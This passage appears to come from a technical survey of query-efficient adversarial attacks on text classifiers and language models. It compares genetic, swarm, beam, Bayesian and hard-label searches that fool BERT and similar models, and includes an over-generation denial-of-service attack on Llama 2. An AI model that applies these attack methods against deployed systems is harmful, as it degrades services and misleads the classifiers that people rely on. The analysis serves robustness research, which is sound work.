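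Zang and colleagues also tested a larger word space, keeping the genetic algorithm and the word vectors but relaxing the three limits on substitutes. The search could consider the 20 nearest words instead of eight, accept words twice as far away, and keep ten words after the language model's ranking instead of four. Against BERT, success rose from 87.5% to 93.5% on IMDB, from 66.2% to 83.5% on SST and from 44.3% to 62.9% on SNLI. These gains are large, but human raters judged fewer of the resulting SST texts to be valid.

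Even this test didn't hold the number of queries constant. Each mutation can now test ten words instead of four, so a search that runs for all 20 generations could use up to

600 + 20 × (60 + 590) = 13,600

queries, compared with 6,160 under the original limits. Some of the improvement may come from the extra queries.

The comparison between the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm has a similar weakness. Zang and colleagues gave both methods a population of 60 and 20 generations, and the particle swarm also did better when they varied these settings. But the two methods may use different numbers of queries per generation, and they didn't count queries.

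### Fifteen comparisons with queries counted

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and SNLI, and an LSTM on the first two. With three word spaces each, this makes 15 comparisons. They put no limit on the number of queries beyond the 20 generations allowed to the two population-based methods. On 1,000 Yelp reviews with BERT as the target model, they obtained these results:

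| Search method | Word vectors: success / queries | WordNet: success / queries | HowNet: success / queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, random order | 29.9% / 61 | 53.9% / 118 | 72.3% / 279 |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2% / 187 | 55.3% / 232 | 92.3% / 344 |
| PWWS | 35.3% / 259 | 58.2% / 395 | 95.1% / 1,300 |
| Greedy | 39.5% / 810 | 63.2% / 1,480 | 93.2% / 3,668 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% / 5,546 | 67.3% / 9,674 | 95.6% / 19,810 |
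| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% / 5,098 | 62.1% / 8,257 | 89.3% / 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% / 20,279 | 74.9% / 28,971 | 96.6% / 62,346 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, so they exclude the queries used in failed attacks. A population-based method could use many queries if it runs through all its generations without succeeding.

With the word vectors, the genetic algorithm's success rate on the reviews was 4.4 percentage points higher than that of ranking by masking, but it used 27 times as many queries. With HowNet, it used 32 times as many and succeeded less often. Greedy search did better than the genetic algorithm in all three word spaces, using at most a third as many queries. The original experiment by Alzantot and colleagues lacked a similar baseline, because its greedy search tried only one random position at a time.

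The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search of width 8 in 11 of the 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in one. It used fewer queries in the other four, all on Yelp, where the reviews are long and beam search needs many queries. Its higher success rate was on short film reviews with the LSTM, at 39.0% against 38.6%, a difference of two reviews out of 500.

The genetic algorithm does better against the simpler methods, with a higher success rate than ranking by masking in 14 comparisons and than greedy search in ten. Its largest advantage over masking was on short film reviews with BERT and HowNet, where its success rate was 80.0%, compared with 53.6% for masking. But greedy search reached 78.6% there with 214 queries, while the genetic algorithm needed 1,670. In the ten comparisons where it beat greedy search, the genetic algorithm led by 0.1 to 6.2 percentage points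 and used about three to fifteen times as many queries.

These results agree with those of Zang and colleagues, who found that the genetic algorithm beat PWWS against BERT in every case that can be compared. It also beat PWWS in 14 of the 15 comparisons by Yoo and colleagues. But PWWS is a weak baseline. It used more queries than greedy search in eight comparisons, and its success rate was 2.5 points lower on average.

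The particle swarm and beam search had the highest success rates overall. The particle swarm's average success rate was 1.2 points higher than that of beam search with width 8, but it used 6.3 times as many queries, even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case. Beam search also changed fewer words. On the Yelp reviews where every method fooled BERT with HowNet substitutes, beam search changed 2.4% of the words, compared with 4.2% for the genetic algorithm and 6.1% for the particle swarm.

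Yoo and colleagues also calculated success rates for different query budgets, up to 20,000 queries for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, ranking succeeded after relatively few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm did worse. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranking for long texts or limited time, and beam search or the particle swarm otherwise.

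SNLI was an exception. With the word vectors, greedy search averaged seven queries per success against BERT, while ranking by masking averaged 22. Ranking uses a query for every word before it makes any change, and the filters had left so few substitutes that testing all of them took fewer queries than ranking the words.

Changing words in a random order shows how much the ranking contributes. With HowNet on Yelp, ranking by masking reached 92.3% and random order reached 72.3%. With the word vectors the difference was only 3.3 points, and on short film reviews it almost disappeared (17.8% against 17.6%). Changing important words first may matter most when there are many options and the similarity limit prevents the search from using them all.

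### What a smaller fixed space saves

A stricter word space usually reduces both the queries per success and the number of successes. On Yelp with BERT, switching from HowNet to the strictly filtered word vectors cut the genetic algorithm's average from 11,015 queries per success to 5,098, but also cut its success rate from 89.3% to 37.6%.

The saving may be smaller than it appears, because these averages exclude failed searches. If a failed search used as many queries as an average successful one, each adversarial text would take about 12,300 queries with HowNet (11,015 / 0.893) and about 13,600 with the word vectors (5,098 / 0.376). This is only a rough check, because the number of queries in a failed search probably differs between the two word spaces. But halving the queries per successful search doesn't necessarily reduce the total for a whole experiment.

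The averages also cover different reviews. A review that the search can flip with a few close synonyms is probably an easy target and might need few queries with HowNet too. A fair measure of the saving would compare queries on the same reviews in both spaces, including failed searches.

A larger word space can lead to fewer queries, since it contains more texts that fool the model. With HowNet, the larger space, the particle swarm averaged 795 queries per success against the LSTM on short film reviews and 398 against BERT on SNLI, compared with 1,592 and 1,248 with the word vectors. HowNet also gave the higher success rate in both cases. The effect depends on the search method, since the genetic algorithm needed more queries with HowNet in all five pairings of model and texts.

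These word spaces exclude words that change the meaning or grammar too much, which has little to do with whether a word would help the search. Such a filter is as likely to remove a useful word as a useless one, and perhaps more likely, since a larger change in meaning may also have a larger effect on the model. Saving queries without losing successes would require removing words for a different reason, such as poor results earlier in the search.

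### Local search and Bayesian optimisation

Later work has found search methods that need far fewer queries in the same word spaces. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a local search that can reverse its earlier decisions. At each step, the search tests every way to replace an original word, restore one, or exchange one substitute for another. It then makes the best change, and stops when none improves the score.

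It is useful for a search to be able to revise earlier substitutions because the effect of one can depend on another. In an example with BERT and an IMDB review, one substitution raised the probability of the label "negative" by 2.9 millionths when made alone and by 4.8 millionths when made after another. These amounts are tiny, but they show that gains don't always shrink as changes accumulate. In a separate test, a version of the local search that could only add substitutions had consistently lower success rates than the full version.

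Liu and colleagues also give a limit on the number of queries. If the word space contains V substitutes, the number of queries per step is roughly proportional to V. If every step must raise the target probability by at least ε, there can be at most 1/ε steps, so the maximum total grows as V/ε and falls in direct proportion to the size of the word space. With 30 substitutes and a minimum gain of 0.01, the worst case would be on the order of 3,000 queries.

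They replaced the search method in five existing attacks with their own local search and left each attack's word space unchanged. The tests covered eight text datasets and 26 target models. They report that local search usually needed about a tenth as many queries as the population-based methods, with equal or higher success. It used somewhat more queries than simple ranking methods but succeeded much more often.

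*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the target model's scores from the texts already tested. For any new text, the statistical model predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search then sends the target model the texts with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a text would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. A text with a mediocre predicted score can still be worth a query if the prediction is very uncertain.

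The predictions rely on a measure of how similar two texts are. For texts s and s′ it is

K(s, s′) = σ² · ∏ exp(−dᵢ / βᵢ),

where dᵢ is 1 if the texts have different words at position i and 0 if they have the same word. The product runs over all positions, and σ² sets the overall scale. The method estimates a value βᵢ for each position from the results so far. If two texts differ only at a position where β is 5, their similarity is 82% of the maximum, so the score of one is a good guide to the score of the other. If β is 0.5, the similarity drops to 14%, which means that a change at that position can have a large effect.

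The method therefore learns which positions matter as it searches, rather than measuring this once at the start, as word importance ranking does. It also uses every earlier result to choose the next query, while a genetic algorithm uses past results only through the candidates that survive.

The time to fit the statistical model grows with the cube of the number of results, so doubling the results makes fitting take about eight times as long. To limit this time, Lee and colleagues divide the text into blocks of consecutive words, search one block at a time and fit the model to a varied sample of earlier results. Once the search finds a text that fools the target model, it uses further queries to look for a successful text with fewer changes.

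They compared their method with each existing attack separately, using that attack's own word space and query budget. The results against BERT include the following:

| Texts | Word space and existing attack | Existing attack: success / queries | Bayesian optimisation: success / queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | WordNet, PWWS | 57.1% / 367 | 77.4% / 217 |
| AG-News | Word vectors, TextFooler | 84.7% / 346 | 96.0% / 154 |
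| AG-News | HowNet, particle swarm | 67.2% / 65,860 | 70.8% / 5,176 |
| Short film reviews | WordNet, PWWS | 82.0% / 143 | 88.3% / 94 |
| Short film reviews | Word vectors, TextFooler | 89.2% / 115 | 95.7% / 67 |
| Short film reviews | HowNet, particle swarm | 90.9% / 6,299 | 90.9% / 403 |
| IMDB | WordNet, PWWS | 97.6% / 1,672 | 99.6% / 449 |
| IMDB | Word vectors, TextFooler | 99.1% / 712 | 99.6% / 339 |
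| IMDB | HowNet, particle swarm | 100.0% / 113,343 | 100.0% / 352 |

These averages include failed attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with Yoo and colleagues' query counts. Lee and colleagues also checked that the saving didn't come from attacking easier texts. On the 262 AG-News articles where both methods fooled BERT using WordNet substitutes, PWWS averaged 311 queries and Bayesian optimisation averaged 154.

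Bayesian optimisation had a smaller advantage over LSH, a ranking method that uses additional trained models to reduce its queries. On IMDB with WordNet, LSH succeeded on 96.3% of reviews with 557 queries, and Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 98.9% with 372.

A large part of the remaining queries go towards reducing the number of changed words. On short film reviews with WordNet, Bayesian optimisation averaged 25 queries before this last stage and 94 with it. A tester who only wanted to know whether BERT could be fooled could skip this stage.

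The particle swarm and Bayesian optimisation had identical success rates on short film reviews, IMDB and Yelp. On Yelp, both reached 98.8%, but the particle swarm used 86,611 queries and Bayesian optimisation used 283. Since two such different methods succeeded equally often, both probably flipped nearly every text that the word space allows. A better search method would then use fewer queries but not raise the success rate.

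The strictness of the filters can matter far more than the search method. TextFooler, which ranks words by deleting them and takes substitutes from the adjusted word vectors, succeeded against BERT on 89.2% of the short film reviews in this experiment. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on the same collection with the same kind of ranking and vectors but with their stricter filters, and succeeded on 17.0%. The two copies of BERT were trained separately, but that probably explains little of the 72-point gap.

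Lee and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with a particle swarm but didn't test a genetic algorithm. Their results suggest that Bayesian optimisation would also need far fewer queries than a genetic algorithm, since Yoo and colleagues found that the particle swarm usually had a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm. The size of the saving is uncertain, because the genetic algorithm usually needed fewer queries than the particle swarm.

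### Small classifiers and present language models

The target models in these experiments are small by present standards, and each was trained for a single task, such as separating positive from negative reviews. All the search methods compared here need score-based access, so they won't work unchanged on a commercial language model that returns only text. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, which would make it harder to detect the small improvements that all these methods rely on.

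How the search methods compare could also depend on the target model. In the results of Zang and colleagues, the particle swarm's lead over PWWS was larger against BERT than against the older BiLSTM in all nine combinations of word space and texts. On IMDB with word vectors, for example, it grew from 16 points to 31. Yoo and colleagues found something similar on short film reviews with HowNet, where beam search led ranking by masking by 8 points against the LSTM and by 28 against BERT. Greedy search came within three points of beam search in both cases. Ranking may do worse against BERT because the importance of a word changes as other words change, so an order measured at the beginning soon goes out of date. If this continues with larger models, the method that needs the fewest queries for BERT could be a poor choice for a current language model.

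Classifying a 300-token review with GPT-6 Astra costs $3.25 per thousand queries. At that price, the 113,343 queries that the particle swarm averaged on IMDB would cost about $368 for a single review, while the 352 queries of Bayesian optimisation would cost about $1.14. Both figures assume that the search would need as many queries against GPT-6 Astra as it did against BERT, which these experiments cannot establish.

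A tester can't assume that adversarial texts found on a small model will fool a larger one. Zang and colleagues used particle swarm search with HowNet to generate texts against a BiLSTM, then tested those texts on BERT. BERT still classified 76% of the IMDB reviews, 65% of the SST sentences and 60% of the SNLI pairs correctly, although both models were trained on the same data.

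## Ablation experiments on shrinking the word space during the search

A search can shrink the word space as it runs, using its own results to drop words or positions that seem unpromising. Researchers usually test whether this saves queries with an ablation, an experiment that runs a method with and without one of its parts and keeps everything else the same.

If an ablation changes only one part of the method, any difference in the results is due to that part, but changing two parts together measures only their joint effect. A part's effect also depends on the rest of the method. For example, two parts may do much the same job, so that removing either one does little harm but removing both does a lot. Detecting this requires testing the method with both parts, with each part alone, and with neither. Genetic algorithms rely on random draws, so the number of queries varies between runs of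 the same search, and an ablation needs enough runs to rule out chance.

### Deleting words from the worst prompt

Zhu and colleagues call their rule adaptive word space reduction (AWSR). In each generation, the search finds the prompt with the lowest fitness, picks two of its words at random and deletes them from the word lists. The idea is that words in a prompt that rarely fools the classifier are probably worse than average. The rule needs no extra queries, because the search has already scored every prompt.

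The invented cat prompts from the earlier example can illustrate two generations of a search with a shrinking word space. Each prompt had three slots, with five possible words per slot, and prompt A ("white", "sitting", "sunny") scored lowest, at 0.2. Suppose the search deletes "white" and "sunny". Crossover and mutation then produce four new prompts.

| Prompt | Colour | Gesture | Weather | Fitness |
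|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | green | stretching | snowy | 0.4 |
| F | brown | sleeping | humid | 0.8 |
| G | white | stretching | humid | 0.6 |
| H | black | sleeping | foggy | 0.6 |

Prompt E is now the worst. If the search deletes "green" and "stretching", the lists shrink as follows.

| | Colour | Gesture | Weather | Possible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white, black, green, brown, grey | sitting, running, sleeping, stretching, jumping | sunny, rainy, foggy, humid, snowy | 125 |
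| After generation 1 | black, green, brown, grey | sitting, running, sleeping, stretching, jumping | rainy, foggy, humid, snowy | 80 |
| After generation 2 | black, brown, grey | sitting, running, sleeping, jumping | rainy, foggy, humid, snowy | 48 |

Deleting four of the 15 words removed 62% of the possible prompts, but these may not have been the right ones to remove. E may have scored badly because of "snowy" or because of bad luck with its five pictures. In the real experiment, "green" and "stretching" were the most common colour and gesture in the most successful prompts.

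Deleted words can also remain in the search through existing prompts. Prompt G still contains "white" and "stretching", and crossover can pass both on to its children. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, AWSR changes only the word lists, and once the starting prompts have been built, only mutation draws from those lists.

Mutation changes an average of 1.4 words per generation in the search, or about 11 over eight generations. If every list held eight words, deleting 16 words evenly across the lists would cut the number of possible prompts from 2.1 million to about 190,000. But only about two of the 11 mutations would otherwise have picked a deleted word, so AWSR would directly change about two of the 1,120 words in the prompts from those eight generations.

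### From 201 queries to 127

Zhu and colleagues ran their search with and without AWSR and stopped each version once its success rate passed 70%. AWSR cut the number of queries by 37%, from 201 to 127. They also report that the success rate stayed high, which the stopping rule guarantees because both versions had to pass 70% to finish.

Changing about two words seems unlikely to save more than a third of the queries. The program may do more than the paper describes, such as replacing deleted words in the existing prompts. The difference could also be largely chance. The main text gives one number for each version, without the number of runs or how much they varied.

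Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose a query means one prompt, so that each generation takes 20 queries, and the number of queries varies between runs with a standard deviation of 60, or three generations. Two runs of the same search would then differ by at least 74 queries about 38% of the time. With ten runs of each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the averages less than 1% of the time. The standard deviation here is only a guess, and without the real one we can't tell how likely chance is to explain the gap.

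The experiment also lacks a control that deletes words at random. AWSR shortens the lists and uses fitness to choose which words to delete. If deleting two random words from the lists saved just as many queries, the fitness scores would not be contributing to the savings.

The main text doesn't specify which animals the ablation covered, and the choice could greatly affect the results. On the classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, prompts filled with random words already succeeded 76.5% of the time for dogs but only 3.0% for chickens. A search for dogs would often pass 70% with its starting prompts, before AWSR deleted any words.

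The main text also doesn't define a query. The most obvious definition, one query per picture, conflicts with the settings because scoring the 20 starting prompts with eight pictures each would take 160 queries, more than the 127 reported for the whole search.

If a query is one prompt, 201 queries would be about ten generations. That exceeds the usual limit of eight, although the 70% threshold may have replaced the limit in this test. A query could instead be one request to Midjourney, the image generator in these experiments. Zhu and colleagues got four pictures per prompt in two other tests, so eight pictures may have taken two requests. Each generation would then take 40 queries, and the search would have shortened from about five generations to about three.

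The definition makes no difference to the percentage saved, but it changes the amount of money by a factor of eight. At DALL·E 3's price of $0.12 per image, the totals are:

| Meaning of one query | Cost without AWSR | Cost with AWSR | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | $24.12 | $15.24 | $8.88 |
| One request for four pictures | $96.48 | $60.96 | $35.52 |
| One prompt with eight pictures | $192.96 | $121.92 | $71.04 |

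### Restoring original words before the search

A search that edits an existing text can also shrink the word space by removing positions. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) does this before its genetic algorithm starts. The method has only hard-label access, so it can't use the model's confidence as fitness.

Like many hard-label methods, it begins with random replacements until the label flips, in this case changing at most 30% of the words. Each word has up to 50 synonyms, taken from the adjusted word vectors. This usually changes far more words than necessary, so the method then restores some of the originals:

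1. It restores each changed word on its own and checks whether the text still fools the model.
2. It ranks the restorations that pass this check by how similar they make the text to the original, according to a neural network that compares sentences.
3. It makes these restorations one after another, and stops just before the model would return to the correct label.

The genetic algorithm then works only on the words that are still changed. Its fitness function is similarity to the original text, and it rejects any candidate that no longer fools the model. To mutate a word, it first tries restoring the original word. If that fails, it tries every synonym and keeps the one that makes the result most similar to the original text.

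Suppose the random stage changed ten words, each with 50 synonyms. The genetic algorithm would have to search 51^10 possible texts, or about 10^17. If the method can restore seven of the words, 51^3 = 132,651 texts remain. Restoring them takes at most 18 queries, ten for the separate checks and up to eight for the restorations in sequence. The genetic algorithm builds its starting population by mutating each changed position once, which takes up to 51 queries per position, so this stage takes at most 153 queries for three positions instead of 510 for ten.

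Maheshwary and colleagues tested their attack against BERT with both the restoring step and the genetic algorithm, with each alone, and with neither. The table gives the share of words changed in the final text, with similarity to the original in brackets.

| Version | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement only | 20.1% (0.60) | 24.3% (0.57) | 34.6% (0.22) |
| With restoring only | 6.0% (0.80) | 9.7% (0.74) | 21.0% (0.26) |
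| With the genetic algorithm only | 4.2% (0.81) | 7.2% (0.74) | 18.0% (0.37) |
| With both | 3.1% (0.89) | 6.7% (0.80) | 16.7% (0.45) |

On IMDB, restoring words reduced the share of changed words by 14.1 percentage points when used alone, but by only 1.1 points when the genetic algorithm followed. The two steps overlap because the genetic algorithm also tries to restore words whenever it mutates them.

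The larger benefit was speed. Without the restoring step, the genetic algorithm was at least five times slower on average. The step probably cut the number of queries by a similar factor, but the paper doesn't report query counts, and some of the time goes to comparing sentences rather than querying the model.

### Hard-label searches with a query budget

Without a query limit, this genetic search changed 10.7% of the words in short film reviews and 3.1% in IMDB reviews when attacking BERT. When Guo and colleagues later limited its queries, it did much worse, changing 31.0% of the words in short reviews with 50 queries and 24.1% with 150. On IMDB, it still changed 18.8% with 1,000 queries. A single mutation can take 51 queries, so a 50-query budget could run out before the search had improved one word.

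The four other hard-label methods in the experiment changed fewer words on all four text collections at every budget. Success rates didn't differ, because all five methods began with the same random replacements.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to earlier methods settling each position once and never returning to it. Their method, LBA, also searches only the positions changed by the random stage, but it can revisit any of them any number of times.

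LBA also screens candidates to avoid wasting queries on poor ones. It changes one word at random, then decides whether to send the new text to the target model. This depends partly on the text's quality and partly on how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. If f(j) is the number of flips at position j, the position's weight is proportional to e^f(j), so a position with three flips has about 7.4 times the weight of a position with one. This is a milder form of word-space reduction because positions with few flips become less likely to be tried but are never removed.

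With 50 queries per short review, LBA changed 14.0% of the words, while the next best method changed 21.6%. With 150 queries, the gap was smaller (12.1% against 14.4%), so better guidance seems to matter most when queries are very scarce.

An ablation supports using earlier flips, which raised the share of search queries that produced a text that fooled BERT from 21.8% to 28.8% and reduced the share of words changed in the final texts from 16.6% to 14.0%. Guo and colleagues give the budget for this test as 100 queries, but the full method's results match those they report for 50. They didn't test a version of LBA that can't revisit positions, so their main explanation for its advantage is untested.

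*HQA-Attack* (2024) describes another hard-label method that restores original words. In an ablation on five text collections with WordCNN as the target model, this step improved the results.

A fixed query budget also makes an ablation clearer. *BufferSearch* (2023) gives each attack the same maximum number of queries and counts the adversarial texts it finds within that limit. An ablation of AWSR could do the same by giving both versions the same number of pictures and comparing their success rates. The result would no longer depend on when a search passed 70%, and it would be clear what counted as a query.

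### Restoring words one at a time

*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents TAMPERS, a method with score-based access that alternates between restoring words and searching. TAMPERS collects up to 50 substitutes for each content word from WordNet and HowNet, tests them all, and records the largest drop in the model's confidence for each word. It then replaces words in order of this drop until the label flips. The replaced words form a shortlist, and the rest of the text stays unchanged.

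TAMPERS next restores the least important word on the shortlist and runs a genetic algorithm on the others. If the search finds a text that still fools the model, TAMPERS restores another word and starts a new search. When a search fails, TAMPERS returns the last successful text. With a shortlist of five words, for example, it might succeed with four and then three changes, fail with two, and return the text with three changes.

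Zhao and colleagues compared running times per text against BERT:

| Texts | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm | TAMPERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2,477 seconds | 1,495 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Short film reviews | 134 seconds | 25 seconds | 11 seconds |
| SST | 43 seconds | 14 seconds | 10 seconds |

The first column shows the genetic algorithm that Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues developed for text. TAMPERS was 25 times faster on IMDB but only four times faster on SST, where sentences average 17 words. A short text has few positions to remove, which would explain the smaller speedup.

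Zhao and colleagues credit the shortlist for the speed, but they didn't run TAMPERS without it, so their comparison isn't an ablation. The three methods also use different substitutes, and TAMPERS has a population of only 10, compared with 60 in the original genetic algorithm. Running times are also a poor guide to the number of queries. The same genetic algorithm took only 43.5 seconds per successful IMDB attack in the original experiment, which used a smaller target model and shortened reviews.

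The number of queries may still be high. A review with 100 content words could take 5,000 queries just to build the shortlist. Each genetic search scores ten texts per generation for up to 100 generations, which can add about 1,000 more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that starting a new search after every restored word requires many queries.

### Searching images in fewer dimensions

The largest measured saving in queries comes from images. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm to find small pixel changes that make a classifier give a particular wrong label. It defines a query as one image sent to the target model.

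A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. GenAttack searches for a smaller pattern of changes and then enlarges it to the size of the image, so each number in the pattern affects several neighbouring pixels. The paper gives the pattern's size as 96. If this means 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, the search chooses 27,648 numbers, about a tenth as many.

GenAttack also adapts its mutation rate. The chance of changing each number is

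max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^n),

where n increases by one whenever the best fitness has failed to improve for 100 steps. The rate starts at 50% and falls to about 30% after five such stalls. The size of the changes shrinks in a similar way, so the search explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

The ablation removed the smaller pattern and the adaptive mutation together. It used 100 images, and the query counts are medians over successful attacks.

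| Target model | Without both parts: success / queries | With both parts: success / queries |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100% / 97,493 | 100% / 11,081 |
| Inception v3 trained on adversarial images | 93% / 163,995 | 95% / 21,966 |

Together, the two parts cut the median number of queries by 89% on the ordinary model and 87% on the defended one, without lowering the success rate. This is much stronger evidence than the AWSR ablation, because the effect is large, it appears on two models, and it is clear what counts as a query. In a separate test, adaptive mutation needed fewer queries than fixed rates, but Alzantot and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the smaller pattern on its own.

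The result may not carry over to text. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object or surface, so changing them together loses little. Neighbouring words lack this similarity, and making one coarse change to a whole phrase is unlikely to leave a readable sentence.

### Limiting the vocabulary to English words

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of shrinking the word space before the search. Its method, EOGen, uses a genetic algorithm to find short prompts that make a language model write far too much, which wastes computing time. The search normally uses only tokens that are English words. In the ablation, it could use almost the model's whole vocabulary, including word fragments and symbols.

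The results below are for Llama 2, a language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They give output length in context windows, where one context window is the longest text the model can normally handle. The last column gives results for short prompts of random words, chosen without a search.

| Measure | English words only | Almost all tokens | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output length | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
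| At least one context window | 17.4% | 29.3% | 14.0% |
| At least two | 4.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| At least four | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Removing the limit substantially weakened the attack only for the longest outputs, although Manu and colleagues state this conclusion without that qualification. Without the limit, the average output was longer and many more outputs reached one context window.

The comparison is also uneven because the search with English words ran for 500 generations and the search with almost all tokens ran for 200. The shorter run may explain why the search with almost all tokens produced fewer extreme outputs. On this model, the search with English words did little better than random words, so the experiment may have had little effect to measure.

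They didn't compare the number of queries needed to reach a given result. The number of prompts in each test allows a rough estimate, if these were all the prompts that each search saved. With 20 prompts per generation, the search with English words saved 863 prompts from about 10,000 queries (86 per thousand), and the search with almost all tokens saved 405 from about 4,000 (101 per thousand). This gives no sign that the smaller vocabulary made the search more efficient.

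### The reductions compared

The methods differ in what they remove and in how well their ablations measure the saving.

| Method | What it removes | Signal | Can it return? | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWSR (Zhu and colleagues) | Two words from the lists in each generation | Lowest fitness, then a random choice | Not to the lists, but crossover can pass on existing copies | 201 to 127 queries (37%), with no spread or random control |
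| Restoring before the search (Maheshwary and colleagues) | Positions | Whether the text still fools the model, then similarity | No | At least five times faster; no query counts |
| LBA (Guo and colleagues) | Positions the random stage left unchanged; others become less likely | Earlier label flips and text quality | Only positions from the random stage | No query count; using earlier flips cut changed words from 16.6% to 14.0% |
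| TAMPERS (Zhao and colleagues) | Positions, one at a time | Drop in the model's confidence | No | No ablation |
| GenAttack (Alzantot and colleagues) | Fine detail in the pattern of pixel changes | None; fixed in advance | No | 97,493 to 11,081 queries (89%), together with adaptive mutation |
| EOGen (Manu and colleagues) | Tokens that aren't English words | None; fixed in advance | No | No query saving measured; mixed effect on output length |

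## What theory says a smaller word space saves and risks

The ablations reported savings of 37% for AWSR and 89% for GenAttack, but neither figure shows how much a shorter word list should save in general. A toy problem gives some idea of the general saving. Each prompt has six slots, and each slot can hold one of eight words, one of which is the best. A prompt's fitness is the number of slots that contain their best word, and one query returns the exact fitness of one prompt.

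Removing two wrong words from every list cuts the number of possible prompts by a factor of 5.6, from 8^6 = 262,144 to 6^6 = 46,656, but the number of queries falls by much less.

### Savings in the toy problem

One of the simplest searches keeps a single prompt. It picks a slot at random, replaces the word with a random other word from the list, and keeps the new prompt unless its fitness is lower. Suppose there are n slots with r words each, and k slots are still wrong. The search picks a wrong slot with probability k/n, and then the best word for it with probability 1/(r − 1). Fixing one more slot therefore takes n(r − 1)/k queries on average. The search never gives up a best word, because that would lower the fitness. If every slot is wrong at the start, the expected total is

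n(r − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) = n(r − 1)Hₙ.

| Slots still wrong | Queries to fix one, eight words per slot | Queries to fix one, six words per slot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| Total | 102.9 | 73.5 |

The shorter lists save 29% of the queries, regardless of the number of slots. With twelve slots, the same cut would make the space 32 times smaller but still save 29%.

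Shorter word lists save less than the size of the space suggests, because the search doesn't have to find all six words at once. Each correct word raises the fitness, so the search can keep it and work on the rest. If the fitness were 1 for the perfect prompt and 0 for every other, the search would have nothing to guide it. Random guessing would then take 262,144 queries on average with the long lists and 46,656 with the short ones, so the short lists would reduce queries by the full factor of 5.6.

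A better search method saves more queries than shorter lists do. With the long lists, a search that takes one slot at a time and tries the other words in random order until the fitness rises needs an average of four queries per slot, or 24 in total. With six words per slot, it needs 18. Switching to this method saves 77% of the queries with the long lists, and shortening the lists then saves 25% of the remaining queries.

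All these savings assume that the removed words are wrong, because a shorter list saves queries only if it contains a larger share of good words. If the search instead deletes two random words from each list, all six best words survive only 0.75^6 = 18% of the time. A search may not need all six, since Zhu and colleagues stopped theirs at a success rate of 70%. Suppose four correct slots are enough. With the full lists, the single-prompt search reaches four in about 40 queries. After random deletion, it can still reach four 83% of the time, but in those cases it takes about 45 queries on average, because some slots no longer have a best word to find.

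### Published run-time results

*The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing, 2016) gives the same formula for OneMax, a standard test problem in which the fitness measures how close each position is to a hidden target. This fitness gives partial credit for near misses, but the proof for the single-prompt search uses only whether each position is right or wrong, so it also covers the toy problem. Starting with k wrong positions, the search needs exactly n(r − 1)Hₖ steps on average. A random starting prompt usually has a correct word or two, which lowers the toy problem's totals slightly, to 97 queries with eight words per slot and 68 with six.

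Doerr and colleagues also analyse a mutation closer to a genetic algorithm's, which changes each position independently with probability 1/n. For long inputs, this takes about e ≈ 2.7 times as many steps, because many mutations change nothing and others change several positions. The number of steps is still roughly proportional to r − 1, so shortening the lists saves about the same percentage of steps.

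The saving would be smaller if the words had a useful order. Doerr and colleagues show that when values closer to the target score better, a mutation favouring small changes needs a number of steps that grows only with powers of the logarithm of r. A slot for the number of animals might have such an order, but a list of weather words has no obvious one.

These results are for a search with one prompt and no crossover. A genetic algorithm gets most of its words from its starting population, and shorter word lists make that population more likely to contain the best ones. With 20 random prompts and eight words per slot, the population contains the best words for all six slots 65% of the time. With six words per slot, this rises to 85%. Crossover can then combine those words into one prompt without waiting for a mutation. AWSR doesn't get this benefit because it shortens the lists only after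 the search has built the starting population.

AWSR also shortens the lists slowly. Cutting all six from eight words to six means deleting 12 words, which takes six generations, or 120 queries with 20 prompts per generation. The single-prompt search would usually have finished by then. If its lists lost two wrong words after every 20 queries, it would save only about a tenth of its queries. Removing a quarter of the words before the search starts would save 29%, which is still less than the reported 37%. The comparison is rough, because the real search has a population and a different stopping rule, but it's another reason to doubt that deletion alone explains the result.

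### When AWSR deletes the right words

AWSR takes its two words from the worst prompt, so the risk depends on how often that prompt contains a helpful word. Suppose that two of the eight words in each slot are helpful, and that the fitness is the number of helpful words in the prompt. A random prompt has no helpful words with probability 0.75^6 = 17.8%. The chance that at least one of 20 random prompts has none is

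1 − (1 − 0.178)^20 = 98%.

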